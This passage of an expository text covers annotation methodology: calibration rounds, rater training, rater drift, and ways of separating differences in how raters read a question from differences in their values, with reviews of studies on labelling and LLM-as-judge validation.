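In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this gap. They used language models to propose principles that might explain people's recorded preferences between pairs of AI replies. A model then decided which reply each principle favoured, if the principle applied. The researchers used several methods, which they call "executors", to turn the principles into a final choice. One executor chose the reply that more of the principles favoured. Another was a language model that read the whole list of principles and made its own choice.

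These two executors used the same principles but agreed on only 73% of the comparisons. Neither was especially good at predicting which reply people had preferred, with the language model right 64.5% of the time and the majority count 60.7%. Clifford and colleagues explain that a language model can fill gaps in the list with its own preferences, so some of its success may not come from the written principles.

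They then discarded weak principles and rewrote others using examples where those principles had failed. Agreement between the two executors rose to 78%, and their accuracy became nearly equal.

Clifford and colleagues also tested whether different models read the same principle the same way. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favoured 72% of the time. Some of the disagreement was random, because a model that judged the same comparisons twice agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time. The gap of about eight percentage points between these rates is a better indication of how much the models' readings differed than the full 28% disagreement.

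Rewriting the principles hardly changed agreement. Agreement on which reply a principle favoured rose to 73%, while agreement on whether a principle applied at all fell from 83% to 81%, mostly because of the weakest model. Clifford and colleagues think the new principles may have been less ambiguous but more complex. A designer who makes a rule more exact may likewise prevent one misunderstanding but cause less skilled raters to make new mistakes.

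## Calibration rounds, discussion and rater training

Raters who did not help write the guidelines may not read them as the designer intended. A calibration round can reveal this before the main work begins. Raters label the same items, compare their answers and agree on how to read the task.

### The steps of a calibration round

Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, describe a typical procedure, based partly on their research unit's own experience:

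1. At least two people label the same sample, perhaps 40 to 50 articles, without seeing each other's answers. They can choose "I don't know" instead of forcing an article into a category.
2. The team calculates an agreement coefficient and picks out the items with conflicting labels.
3. The raters discuss these items and look for definitions that are ambiguous or imprecise.
4. The team revises the guidelines, for instance by adding a category or merging two.
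5. The same people label again. Two rounds are usually enough, but the team can hold more if agreement is still too low.

The raters work separately in the first step because Daniel might otherwise copy Ruth's answers, and the team would never learn that he reads the task differently. The third step takes the most judgement because a conflict may come from a slip, an ambiguous item or a gap in the guidelines, and a new rule will help only with the last.

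The final step should use new items. If Ruth and Daniel spend ten minutes agreeing that the remark about the missing bracket is not harmful, they will agree about it next time too, even if neither has changed how they read "harmful". The team should also be careful about merging categories. If raters can't agree on which replies are "offensive" and which are "dangerous", using a single label for both will remove the disagreement, but the ratings will no longer show which of the two a rater meant.

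### A worked case: unstated premises in tweets

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes a calibration in unusual detail. Raters had to find enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, in tweets about covid-19 and immigration. For example, someone who refuses a covid-19 vaccine because she wants to have children one day has left out the premise that the vaccine causes infertility.

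Three linguistics students labelled 156 tweets in four sets and met after each set. For the first set, they had some training but few fixed rules, and had to come up with their own categories. Their agreement on whether a tweet contained an enthymeme was hardly better than chance (alpha = 0.018).

After the first meeting, the students also had to write out each argument, with the premises and the conclusion in separate boxes. They had to either name the pattern of reasoning, such as supporting a policy because it serves a good goal, or write the pattern out in full. A student could no longer report a missing premise just because the tweet seemed to hint at something. Agreement improved in the second set.

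The students also kept finding tweets that complained about politics in general, and couldn't tell whether these were within the project's scope. Before the third set, the team therefore divided the two topics into subtopics and gave examples of the unstated claims that counted. Alpha rose to 0.454.

The sharper rise came with the second change, which filled a gap in the guidelines. This suggests that the students had been using different criteria to decide which tweets qualified. But as in the Llama 2 study by Chehbouni and colleagues, the later items may have been easier, and the raters had gained practice. With only about 40 tweets in each set, chance could also account for part of the rise.

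In the fourth set, alpha fell to 0.310. Pastor and Oostdijk later reviewed the written arguments and found that Annotator 1 had produced runs of poor work throughout, especially towards the end of a set. Some arguments were off-topic, and others ignored the required structure. Pastor and Oostdijk suspected lapses of attention or mental overload, and left this annotator out of the final project. They did so after all four sets were finished, so the exclusion did not contribute to the rise in alpha from 0.018 to 0.454.

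In the fourth set, Annotators 1 and 3 agreed well, with a kappa of 0.746. Alpha among all three was only 0.310, so Annotator 2 must have disagreed with both of them. A team that used only these figures to remove the person who lowered agreement would have removed Annotator 2 and kept the annotator whose work was unreliable. Pastor and Oostdijk could avoid this mistake because they had the students' reasoning as well as their labels.

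Five annotators then labelled all 1,482 tweets. They had attended a two-hour introduction to argumentation, gone through the guidelines with an expert and received feedback on a practice batch. They also discussed a reference set of 186 tweets that all five had labelled. After that, the guidelines stayed the same, but agreement still varied widely between batches. The figures below are for three labels: unstated premise, unstated conclusion and neither.

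| Annotators (numbered afresh for the final project) | Alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.753, 0.693 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.544, 0.381, 0.324 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.280, 0.218 |

Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that agreement depended mainly on who did the labelling. The table supports this, though in the middle row agreement also varied when the same three people labelled different batches. The tweets may have differed in difficulty, or the annotators may have been more tired for some batches. Either way, shared training and a rulebook did not bring all five annotators to the same standard.

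### What happens when a newcomer joins

Raters who work together for several rounds may come to rely on understandings that nobody has written down. A newcomer who has only the guidelines may then label the same items quite differently.

This may have happened in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (Baes, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Annotators read news articles and Reddit posts that mentioned conditions such as schizophrenia, and decided whether each text expressed stigma. Before the third round, a doctoral student who specialised in stigma replaced one of the three annotators. Baes and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, a coefficient similar to kappa.

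| Pair | Round 2 (120 texts) | Round 3 (150 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| The two returning annotators | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| First returning annotator and the third annotator | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Second returning annotator and the third annotator | 0.81 | 0.11 |

In Round 3, the newcomer replaced the professor who had been the third annotator in Round 2. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, while the returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. These figures imply that the newcomer was the one who saw stigma in at least about nine out of ten disagreements with either colleague. Carelessness would probably have produced errors in both directions, so the newcomer seems to have consistently drawn the line in a different place. The labels are not enough to tell whether the newcomer read "stigma" more broadly, had a lower threshold or reacted more strongly to the texts.

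A new rule in round 3 also complicates the comparison. Annotators now had to distinguish texts that display stigma from texts that merely discuss it. The rule can't easily explain the whole drop, because the two returning annotators agreed about as well as before. But they already knew how the team had handled earlier cases, and the newcomer had to learn the rule without that experience.

The rule was also open to more than one reading. Suppose a woman writes that her employer mocked her diagnosis. In the version that Baes and colleagues gave to language models, her text counts as stigma because it describes someone else's stigmatising act. In their summary of the annotators' rule, it counts only if the passage itself displays stigmatising language, treatment or beliefs. A newcomer could follow the first version and a colleague the second, and both could reasonably claim to be following the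 rule.

Before the fourth round, the team rewrote the rule for distinguishing expressed stigma from experienced stigma and trained the annotators on borderline cases. Baes and colleagues give separate agreement figures only for the second and third rounds, so it is unclear whether the newcomer's labels moved closer to the other annotators'.

### Which disagreements discussion can settle

Some teams try to agree on what important terms mean before anyone labels an item. Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, propose a procedure with a "conceptual alignment" phase, in which researchers identify and define the task's main concepts. Labelling can't begin until every rater accepts the definitions. The raters then work independently, compare their answers and look for the cause of each conflict.

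Each cause has its own remedy. The team rewrites unclear guidelines, and returns to the definitions when raters differ in background knowledge. A rater who has treated two equivalent items differently reconsiders them, and one who has made a slip corrects it. If an item has several possible meanings, the raters argue for their interpretations and try to agree on one. Oortwijn and colleagues call this "interpretive disagreement", but here it counts as item ambiguity, because the raters already agree on what the task means.

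They describe two projects. In the first, annotators judged whether paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine contained evidence about his theory of knowledge. Some disagreements concerned paragraphs in which Quine only described other philosophers' views, so the team added a rule that these did not count as evidence. Kappa was about 0.65 before the discussions and 1 afterwards. The kappa of 1 means little by itself, since the annotators were relabelling paragraphs they had just discussed, and the procedure aims for complete agreement.

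In the second project, annotators skipped the alignment phase and checked articles in a philosophy journal for "wide-scope" claims, which cover several decades, periods or intellectual movements. Kappa was about 0.71 for the whole task but only 0.45 for the two questions about wide-scope claims. In discussion, the annotators found that they had understood the term differently. This suggests that the missing definition lowered agreement, but the two questions might have been harder anyway.

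The annotators settled these conflicts one at a time. Oortwijn and colleagues warn that this isn't enough, because the new understanding of the term may also change labels everyone had agreed on. For example, two annotators may both have found a wide-scope claim in an article, one because it covered forty years and the other because it covered two schools of thought. If the team then decides that forty years is too short, the first annotator's reason no longer holds.

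In the second project, the annotators attributed 62% of their disagreements to inconsistent labelling, 21% to an unclear task or guidelines, 10% to uneven background knowledge and 7% to slips. The 21% could be too low, because an annotator without a fixed definition of "wide-scope" might read it differently on different days, and the resulting disagreements would look like inconsistent labelling.

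Discussion cannot settle every disagreement. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Mike Schaekermann and colleagues had crowdworkers discuss items they had labelled differently in two tasks, one fairly objective and one subjective (detecting sarcasm). Discussion made answers more accurate overall. Whether a group could settle a case depended on how divided its members were at the start and why, and on how much and how well they discussed it.

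Whether discussion helps probably depends on why the raters disagree. Ruth can point out a sentence that Daniel overlooked, and if they find that they read "harmful" differently, they can ask the designer which meaning to use. But discussion won't show whether an ambiguous comment was sarcastic, and raters who understand each other but hold opposed values may have nothing left to explain.

Some projects let one person decide unresolved cases. Oortwijn and colleagues call this person a "dictator" and advise against the practice because a forced decision hides the weakness in the task that caused the disagreement. They prefer to improve the definitions or, if that fails, to publish the items and mark them as unresolved.

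### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists have long had a similar problem with managers who rate employees. One approach was to warn managers against common errors, such as giving everyone high scores or letting one good quality influence every score, but the results were inconsistent. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed frame-of-reference training in 1981 as an alternative. It teaches raters what to look for and what each score means, so they share one idea of good performance.

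Suppose Ruth and Daniel supervise a call centre and must each rate an employee's "customer service" from 1 to 5. The employee solved a caller's problem but sounded bored throughout. Ruth gives him a 2 because she thinks service is mostly about manner, and Daniel gives him a 5 because he solved the problem.

In a typical training session, the trainer explains that "customer service" covers both the solution and the manner, and describes the behaviour that deserves a low, middling or high score. Ruth and Daniel then rate several recorded calls. After each one, the trainer reveals and explains the score that a panel of experts gave. If the experts gave the bored employee a 3, Ruth learns to give more credit for the solution and Daniel learns to take more off for the tone.

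Woehr and Huffcutt (1994), in *Rater training for performance appraisal*, combined the results of earlier experiments on four kinds of training. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy the most, with an average effect size of 0.83. This means that trained raters were, on average, 0.83 standard deviations more accurate than untrained raters, where the standard deviation measures how much individual raters vary.

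*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with more than four times as many studies. It confirmed that the training works, but found a lower average effect size of 0.50. If accuracy follows a bell curve, this means the average trained rater would be more accurate than about 69% of untrained raters. The earlier effect size would put that figure at about 80%.

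Some of the improvement may come from practice. *Rater training* describes an experiment in which repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. It also notes that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier for the training to look effective.

The benefit of training may also depend on the performance being rated. *Beyond rating accuracy*, which draws on data from four studies, reports that training was most effective at helping raters identify poor performance and that the setting made little difference.

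"Accuracy" in these studies usually means closeness to the experts' scores. The results are good evidence that people can learn a standard and apply it to performances they haven't seen, but they don't show that the standard is right. If the experts had undervalued a friendly manner, successful training would have taught the managers to undervalue it too.

### Explaining the question while people answer

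Training happens before rating begins, but some misunderstandings come up only when a person meets an awkward case. For example, a survey might ask whether a household has bought any furniture, and a respondent who has just bought a floor lamp must decide whether it counts. In a strictly standardised interview, the interviewer reads the question as written and leaves the respondent to interpret it.

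In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?*, Schober and Conrad (1997) had some professional interviewers follow the standardised method and let others explain in their own words what a question meant. The interviewers asked questions from large government surveys. Respondents answered on behalf of fictional people, using descriptions of those people's homes, jobs and purchases, so the researchers knew the correct answer to every question under the survey's official definitions.

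When the case was simple, as with the purchase of a table, nearly all answers were correct in both standardised and conversational interviews. When it was awkward, as with the floor lamp, 28% of answers were correct in the standardised interviews and 87% in the conversational ones. The conversational interviews took more than three times as long.

This is some of the clearest evidence that correcting how people read a question can change their answers. The respondents had the facts in front of them, and it's hard to see how their values could affect whether they counted a lamp as furniture. A few may have misread the descriptions, but that wouldn't account for how much explaining the question helped. Unlike most calibration rounds, the study also had a correct answer, set by the official definition, that didn't depend on what other respondents said.

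In later experiments, Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, found that respondents understood questions better when interviewers explained terms on request, and best when interviewers also offered explanations without being asked. Someone who has always thought of lamps as furniture has no reason to ask whether they count. Ruth likewise won't ask whether "harmful" covers insults if she has always assumed it does.

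The method also works outside the laboratory, though its accuracy is harder to measure there because researchers don't know the true answers. In *Clarifying Question Meaning*, Conrad and Schober (2000) therefore interviewed people twice. The first interview was standardised for everyone, and the second was conversational for some and standardised for the rest. Answers changed more often in the conversational group, which suggests that some people in it had misunderstood the questions at first.

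One risk of conversational interviewing is that each interviewer will explain the question differently. Conrad and Schober (1999), in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, accept that the method may standardise what a question means but can't guarantee that interviewers behave alike. If one interviewer counts lamps as furniture and another doesn't, their different readings will replace the respondents' own, and answers will be more alike among people who had the same interviewer. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018), in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, looked for this pattern in a national face-to-face survey and found no substantial or frequent increase in interviewer effects.

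A rating project can use this method by letting raters send questions to the designer while they work. The designer should add each answer to the guidelines and send it to everyone. Otherwise, only the raters who asked will know, for example, that hurt feelings don't count.

### What a rise in agreement proves

If agreement rises after calibration, the raters may have come to share a reading of the task, but there are other possible explanations.

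A junior rater may defer to a senior colleague. Suppose Daniel still thinks "harmful" means likely to cause injury, but Ruth has run the project for years, and he doesn't want to argue with her about every rude reply. He starts to guess what she would say, so their labels match more often, but he would go back to his own reading if she left.

Raters can also defer to answers they have already seen. In the enthymeme project, two additional validators reviewed each tweet after seeing the original annotators' work. They agreed with the annotators more often than the annotators had agreed with each other. Pastor and Oostdijk do not take this as evidence that the majority was right, and they calculated their agreement figures from the original labels only.

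The raters may also have learned an arbitrary rule. Some tweets in the same project were unclear because they replied to messages the annotators couldn't see. The guidelines told annotators to label all of these as containing no enthymeme. This practical rule makes labels match, but the author of such a tweet may well have left out a premise.

Finally, agreement may have risen because a dissenting rater left the team. Suppose Ruth and Daniel agree on 90 of 100 replies, and a third rater, Omar, agrees with each of them on 60. Average agreement between pairs is (90 + 60 + 60) / 3, or 70%. If Omar leaves, it rises to 90%, although nobody has changed an answer. If only Omar had read the guidelines correctly, his departure makes the labels more consistent but less useful.

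The last two explanations show why agreement is different from validity. Ratings agree when raters give the same answers, and they are valid when those answers measure what the requester wanted to know. When the requester wants one standard applied, low agreement limits validity, because two raters who give opposite answers to the same question can't both be right. But high agreement can't establish validity, so the team needs to check the ratings against something outside the group of raters, such as the requester's own decisions on a sample of items. If "harmful" means likely to cause injury, a doctor could check the replies that give medical advice.

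A team can tell the explanations apart if it plans for this before the first discussion. Each rater should record a label and a short reason for every item while working alone, and the team should keep these records even if the labels later change. After the discussion, the raters separately label a new set of items. A second group that has seen only the revised guidelines labels the same set. The table shows what the team could expect in each case.

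| Explanation for the rise | Original raters, working alone on new items | New raters with only the guidelines | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared reading | They still agree | They agree with the original raters if the guidelines express the reading clearly | Raters who once cited different features now cite the same ones |
| Deference to a senior colleague | Agreement falls, unless the junior rater can predict the senior's answers | They often disagree with the senior rater | The junior rater gives up earlier reasons without explaining why |
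| An arbitrary rule | They still agree | They agree too, but the requester may reject the labels | Raters cite the rule and say little about the item |
| A lost dissenter | Those who remain agree no more than they did before | Some may label items as the dissenter did | The remaining raters' reasons have not changed |

These patterns are only a guide, and several explanations may be true at once. For example, Daniel may defer to Ruth at first and gradually come to share her reading of the task.

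The team also needs to separate the effect of discussion from the effects of practice and easier items. It can randomly assign half the raters to discuss their answers while the others spend the same time labelling more items alone. Both halves then label the same new items. If agreement rises equally in both, the discussion probably wasn't responsible.

### Drift over time

Raters who share a reading of the task at the start of a project may not keep it, a problem called rater drift. They may forget a rule, get tired, or slowly change their idea of what counts. They may also come to rely on their own criteria, as two of the annotators did in the experiment by Ruggeri and colleagues. The annotators in the enthymeme project said their work became noticeably worse after about two hours in a day.

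If only one rater drifts, agreement will usually fall and the team may notice. Drift is harder to spot when it affects everyone. Suppose Ruth and Daniel spend a month labelling replies full of vicious insults, and by the end the remark about the missing bracket seems so mild that neither would call it offensive any more. They agree as well as they did in the first week, but a researcher who compared the two periods might conclude that the assistant had become more polite.

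To detect changes in how raters judge items over time, the designer can mix items from the first week into later batches without identifying them to the raters. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each marked 20 of 50 replies as offensive in the first week but only 12 of the same 50 in the sixth. Since the replies are the same, the raters must have changed how they judge them. Raters may remember striking items and repeat their old labels, so the designer should choose ordinary ones and leave several weeks between the two ratings.

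Repeated items reveal a change but don't show which week's labels were better. The raters may have become less sensitive, or they may have misread a rule in the first week and understood it by the sixth. The designer can compare both sets of labels with the requester's decisions on the same items. If the later labels are worse, the raters need to review the guidelines, and someone should recheck the items they have labelled since the last good batch. If the later labels are better, the early batches need redoing.

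## How to tell a difference in reading from a difference in values

A designer who finds that Ruth ticked "yes" and Daniel ticked "no" can ask them more questions or look for patterns in the ratings. Looking for patterns is often cheaper, but it rarely shows whether the raters understood the question differently or disagreed about the answer.

### Going back to the raters

The simplest test is to ask raters to restate the question. The designer shows each rater a reply they have already labelled and asks, "What does a reply have to do for you to tick 'yes'?" If Ruth and Daniel read "harmful" differently, Ruth might write "insult somebody" and Daniel "get somebody hurt". The designer can then ask, "What could you learn about this reply that would change your rating?" Ruth might change hers if she learned that the user had asked for jokes at his own expense. Daniel might change his if he learned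 that the spreadsheet calculated drug doses and the assistant's explanation was wrong. If they shared a reading and differed only in their values, they would describe the question the same way, and learning more about the reply would not bring their ratings together.

Restatements are weak evidence on their own. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites psychology research that found people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision, and may make up a reason afterwards. The designer can check a restatement against the rater's other labels. If Ruth says she looks for insults, she should have ticked "yes" for nearly every reply that contains one.

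Another test is to split the criterion into two narrower questions, one about offence and one about injury, as in Chalmers's method of elimination. If Ruth and Daniel agree on both, they may have disagreed only about what "harmful" means.

However, different values can produce the same result. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both take "harmful" to mean "bad for the user overall". They agree that the remark about the bracket is offensive and will injure nobody, but Ruth thinks the insult outweighs the help and Daniel thinks the opposite. Their answers to the narrow questions match, as they would if they had read "harmful" differently. So the designer also needs to ask for an overall judgement without using the disputed word, such as "Is the insult serious enough to reject the reply?" Raters who differ only in their reading will agree on the answer, while raters who weigh the insult differently will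 not.

The designer can also explain the question and have the same raters judge the same replies again. Suppose the designer tells Ruth and Daniel that "harmful" means likely to cause injury and that offence does not count. If they disagreed because they read the word differently, they will now agree. But a definition can also make ratings match when raters' values differ, so the second round should collect two answers from each rater, one under the definition and one to the question about rejecting the reply.

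The table shows what each source of disagreement predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Source | Restating the question | Splitting the criterion | Judging again after clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | Raters describe different questions | They agree on every part, and on whether to reject the reply | Their ratings match |
| Different beliefs | They describe the same question but expect different facts | They disagree about a factual part, such as whether the user will be upset | They still disagree until they see evidence, unless the definition makes that fact irrelevant |
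| Different attitudes | They describe the same question, and no fact would bring them together | They agree on the factual parts but not on whether to reject the reply | Their ratings may match, but they still disagree about rejecting the reply |
| Item ambiguity | They describe the same question but explain the item differently | They disagree about what the item means | They still disagree until they see more context |
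| A slip | They describe the same question | They agree on every part | One of them corrects the slip, with or without the clarification |

Some ratings change when people judge the same items again, so the designer needs a comparison group that repeats the task without clarification. Conrad and Schober's repeated survey interviews included such a group. If 40% of ratings change in the group that receives the clarification and 25% change in the comparison group, the clarification accounts for about 15 percentage points of the change.

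All of these tests require the designer to explain the question without deciding how much an insult matters, which may be impossible when the criterion is moral.

### Rating the same items twice

Repeating the task without clarification can also be informative. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed comparing how well raters agree with one another with how well each agrees with their own earlier answers. They expected the two measures together to show why raters disagree, as in the table below.

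| | Raters agree with one another | Raters disagree with one another |
|---|---|---|
| **Each repeats their earlier answer** | Straightforward item | Different perspectives |
| **Answers change** | Systematic errors, or values that have changed | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work |

The researchers tried this on four tasks, with 50 items each. Raters judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something. The researchers chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed strongly. Sixteen people completed all four tasks and repeated them two weeks later.

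| Task | Agreement between two raters | Agreement of a rater with their earlier answer | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Whether a sentence follows | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Reference | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

Raters changed their own answers about a quarter of the time, and even the most consistent rater repeated only 81.5% of theirs. Two different raters disagreed about a third of the time, so much of that disagreement may have come from raters' inconsistency with themselves. The last column gives a rough idea of how much came from lasting differences between people, whether in reading, belief or attitude.

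The difference was largest when raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task where people's values probably matter least. Jiang and de Marneffe had found gaps in the guidelines for a task of this kind, so some raters may have settled on their own rules and kept to them. But with only 16 people and 50 items, the larger difference could be due to chance.

Abercrombie and colleagues tested their scheme by having two language researchers label the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The researchers hardly agreed on some tasks (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47), and their final labels had no detectable relationship to either kind of agreement. Abercrombie and colleagues accept that their experiments failed to show that the scheme can separate subjectivity from ambiguity.

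Even if the scheme had worked, it could not have separated readings from values. If Ruth always reads "harmful" as "offensive", she will give the same ratings two weeks later, just as she would if they came from a firm dislike of rudeness. A rater who has misread a clear rule may also be consistent. Conversely, a rater may change an answer because she understood a vague question differently the second time. Repeating a task can therefore help to separate lasting differences from temporary ones, but it can't show what caused either kind.

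### Uncertain raters and divided groups

Raters can also show how sure they are while they rate. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested a method in which each rater marks a range of acceptable scores instead of choosing one. A wide range suggests the rater is unsure. Narrow ranges in different places on the scale suggest the raters are sure of different answers.

Chen and Zhang define an item's ambiguity as the average width of its ranges. To measure disagreement, they calculate how much of each rater's range overlaps with another rater's, and subtract the overlap they would expect if the other range had been placed at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected overlap equals the width of the other range. They then add up the results for each rater, average them across raters and reverse the sign, so that a higher number means more disagreement. Suppose Ruth and Daniel rate two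 comments for toxicity:

| | Ruth's range | Daniel's range | Ambiguity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comment | 0.7–0.9 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.2 | 0 overlap, 0.2 expected: 0.2 |
| Second comment | 0.2–0.8 | 0.2–0.8 | 0.6 | Complete overlap (1), 0.6 expected: −0.4 |

Chen and Zhang provide more context for ambiguous items. For those that cause disagreement, they have a small group discuss the item and write a guideline for future raters.

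They tested these remedies on 50 pairs of words, which raters judged for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which raters judged for toxicity. For each task, they recruited three separate groups of 25 people. One group had no help, another saw context, and the third received the guidelines. The context was an example sentence for each word in the similarity task, and the earlier comment that the writer was answering in the toxicity task.

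| | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Change in ambiguity when the most ambiguous items had context | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Change in disagreement when the most disputed items had guidelines | −22.2% | −11.2% |

These figures are for the top 10% of items, or five items per task. Items with extreme scores tend to get less extreme scores when rated again, even if nothing else changes. But only context significantly reduced ambiguity and only guidelines significantly reduced disagreement, so this tendency probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

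The benefits did not clearly extend to the full set of items. Context reduced average ambiguity. Average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word similarity and 3.54% for toxicity, but neither increase was statistically significant. The guidelines had no significant effect on either measure. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each item only the remedy it seemed to need, average ambiguity and disagreement both fell, but not significantly.

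Their measure of "disagreement" combines differences in reading with differences in values. Ruth and Daniel could mark the ranges they do for the first comment because they understand "toxic" differently or because they object to different things. The guidelines could also settle either kind of difference. One guideline classed opposites such as "light" and "dark" as similar, which is hard to object to on moral grounds. Another classed demeaning or condescending comments as likely to be toxic, which might overrule a rater who sees nothing wrong with condescension.

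The guidelines reduced disagreement less for toxicity, and Chen and Zhang suspect that disagreements about toxicity are harder to resolve. Differences in values could be one reason, but the toxicity guidelines also contained vague words such as "condescending". Each group had different people in it, so the results can't show whether any individual came to understand the question differently.

A side effect of the guidelines is better evidence of different readings. For the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but significantly increased ambiguity. Chen and Zhang think the guidelines led raters to notice more ways words could be related. If so, some raters had been sure of their answers only because they had not thought of the alternatives.

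### Letting raters mark every defensible answer

Some disagreement appears only because raters must choose one answer. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a reply is harmful. Twenty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 60 would accept either. If everyone has to choose one answer, and 15 of the 60 choose "yes" and 45 choose "no", the count is 35 "yes" to 65 "no", and about 46% of pairs of raters disagree. Yet only about 8% of pairs hold incompatible views, with one person accepting only "yes" and the other only "no".

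Guerdan and colleagues describe the process with this equation:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of raters who would accept each set of answers after careful thought. E adds their errors, and F describes how they choose one answer from the set. The result, O, is the distribution of ticks the researcher sees.

When some raters would accept more than one answer but the form lets them pick only one, researchers can't tell from the recorded answers how many raters would accept both. A split of 35 "yes" to 65 "no" could come from 35 people who accept only "yes" and 65 who accept only "no", or from a group in which some people accept both. Adding an option such as "maybe", with instructions to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, can solve this problem.

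The problem affects AI developers who use one language model to judge another's replies and choose the judge whose ratings best match people's. In one test, Guerdan and colleagues used existing toxicity ratings, in which people had given only one answer. Nobody had recorded what share of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers had to assume a figure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge when they assumed 20% or less, but Mistral Small was the best when they assumed 40%.

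The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested 9 commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. Standard methods based on forced choice selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This figure measures how much performance is lost by choosing the wrong judge, not how much of the raters' disagreement was only apparent.

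Response sets don't show why a rater accepts two answers, so the designer can ask anyone who marks both "yes" and "no" what the answer depends on. "It depends on whether rudeness counts" suggests that the rater sees two readings, while "it depends on whether the user was upset" points to a missing fact. A rater who can't decide whether a small insult matters may be torn between values. But a rater who has thought of only one reading will mark only one answer, so response sets miss the differences in reading that raters are least aware of.

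### The two parts of an ambiguity score

DELTA, the ambiguity score that Dong and colleagues developed for rules, also separates indecision from disagreement. As before, a verdict is 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 when a rater's answers favour neither.

The score comes from the chance that two verdicts conflict. Dong and colleagues treat each verdict as the probability that the rater would permit the case if forced to choose. If the average verdict is m, two randomly selected raters will permit and prohibit the case, in that order, with probability m(1 − m). They could also do so in the opposite order, so the total chance of conflict is 2m(1 − m). This can't exceed 0.5, and dividing by 0.5 gives a score from 0 to 1:

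d = 4m(1 − m)

The score can be split into two parts. If x is an individual verdict and s² is the variance of the verdicts, the average of x² is m² + s². The average of x(1 − x) is therefore m − m² − s², or m(1 − m) − s². Rearranging this and multiplying by 4 gives:

4m(1 − m) = 4 × average of x(1 − x) + 4s²

The first term on the right is the within-rater part, which is above 0 only if some verdicts are 0.5. The second is the between-rater part, which is above 0 only if raters give different verdicts. In the table, four raters judge three cases, each with an average verdict of 0.5.

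| Verdicts | Within-rater part | Between-rater part | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The total is the same each time, so a designer needs to see both parts. A high within-rater part may mean that raters are unsure, or that they are all certain the rule doesn't cover the case. If they are certain of that, the designer should add a rule.

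Values can cause the between-rater part, for instance when raters want to protect speakers on their own side. To test the score, Dong and colleagues asked Americans to apply 20 university speech rules to 20 real campus controversies. Thirty people judged each rule, with equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and Independents.

A researcher looking for the effect of values could start by calculating how much of the between-rater part comes from differences between the parties. All of it does if every Democrat gives one verdict and every Republican gives the other. But even that wouldn't prove values were responsible, because members of different parties may also understand a word such as "violence" differently. Showing raters two cases that are identical except for the speaker's politics would be more informative. If the rule doesn't mention politics, a rater who permits one speech and prohibits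 the other is probably not just applying a different reading of the rule.

Dong and colleagues also had language models play different kinds of people and give scores. Across 20 rules in one field, these scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from real raters, so simulated raters are not yet a good substitute for people in this test.

### Reconstructing each rater's rules

Oesterling and colleagues try to work out each rater's personal rules from their labels. They call the result an Annotator Policy Model. The method has four steps:

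1. **List the concepts that might matter.** A language model reads a collection of texts and picks out words and phrases related to safety. In one collection, the team removed near-duplicates and merged related terms to leave 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. **Record which concepts each text contains.** A program notes only that a text mentions a weapon, for example, and not whether the mention is harmful.
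3. **Fit a simple model to each rater's labels.** The model treats a text as safe unless it finds evidence against it. In one version, concepts add points until the total is high enough for an "unsafe" label. In the other, the model is a list of rules such as "if A and B are both present, the text is unsafe".
4. **Compare the models.** Rules that appear in one rater's model but not another's suggest where the two raters differ.

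The researchers first tested the method with five language models as raters. The fitted models predicted between 71% and 83% of these raters' labels on new texts, depending on the rater and the collection. The lists of rules sometimes missed many of the texts a rater had labelled unsafe, and for one rater they identified only 47% of them.

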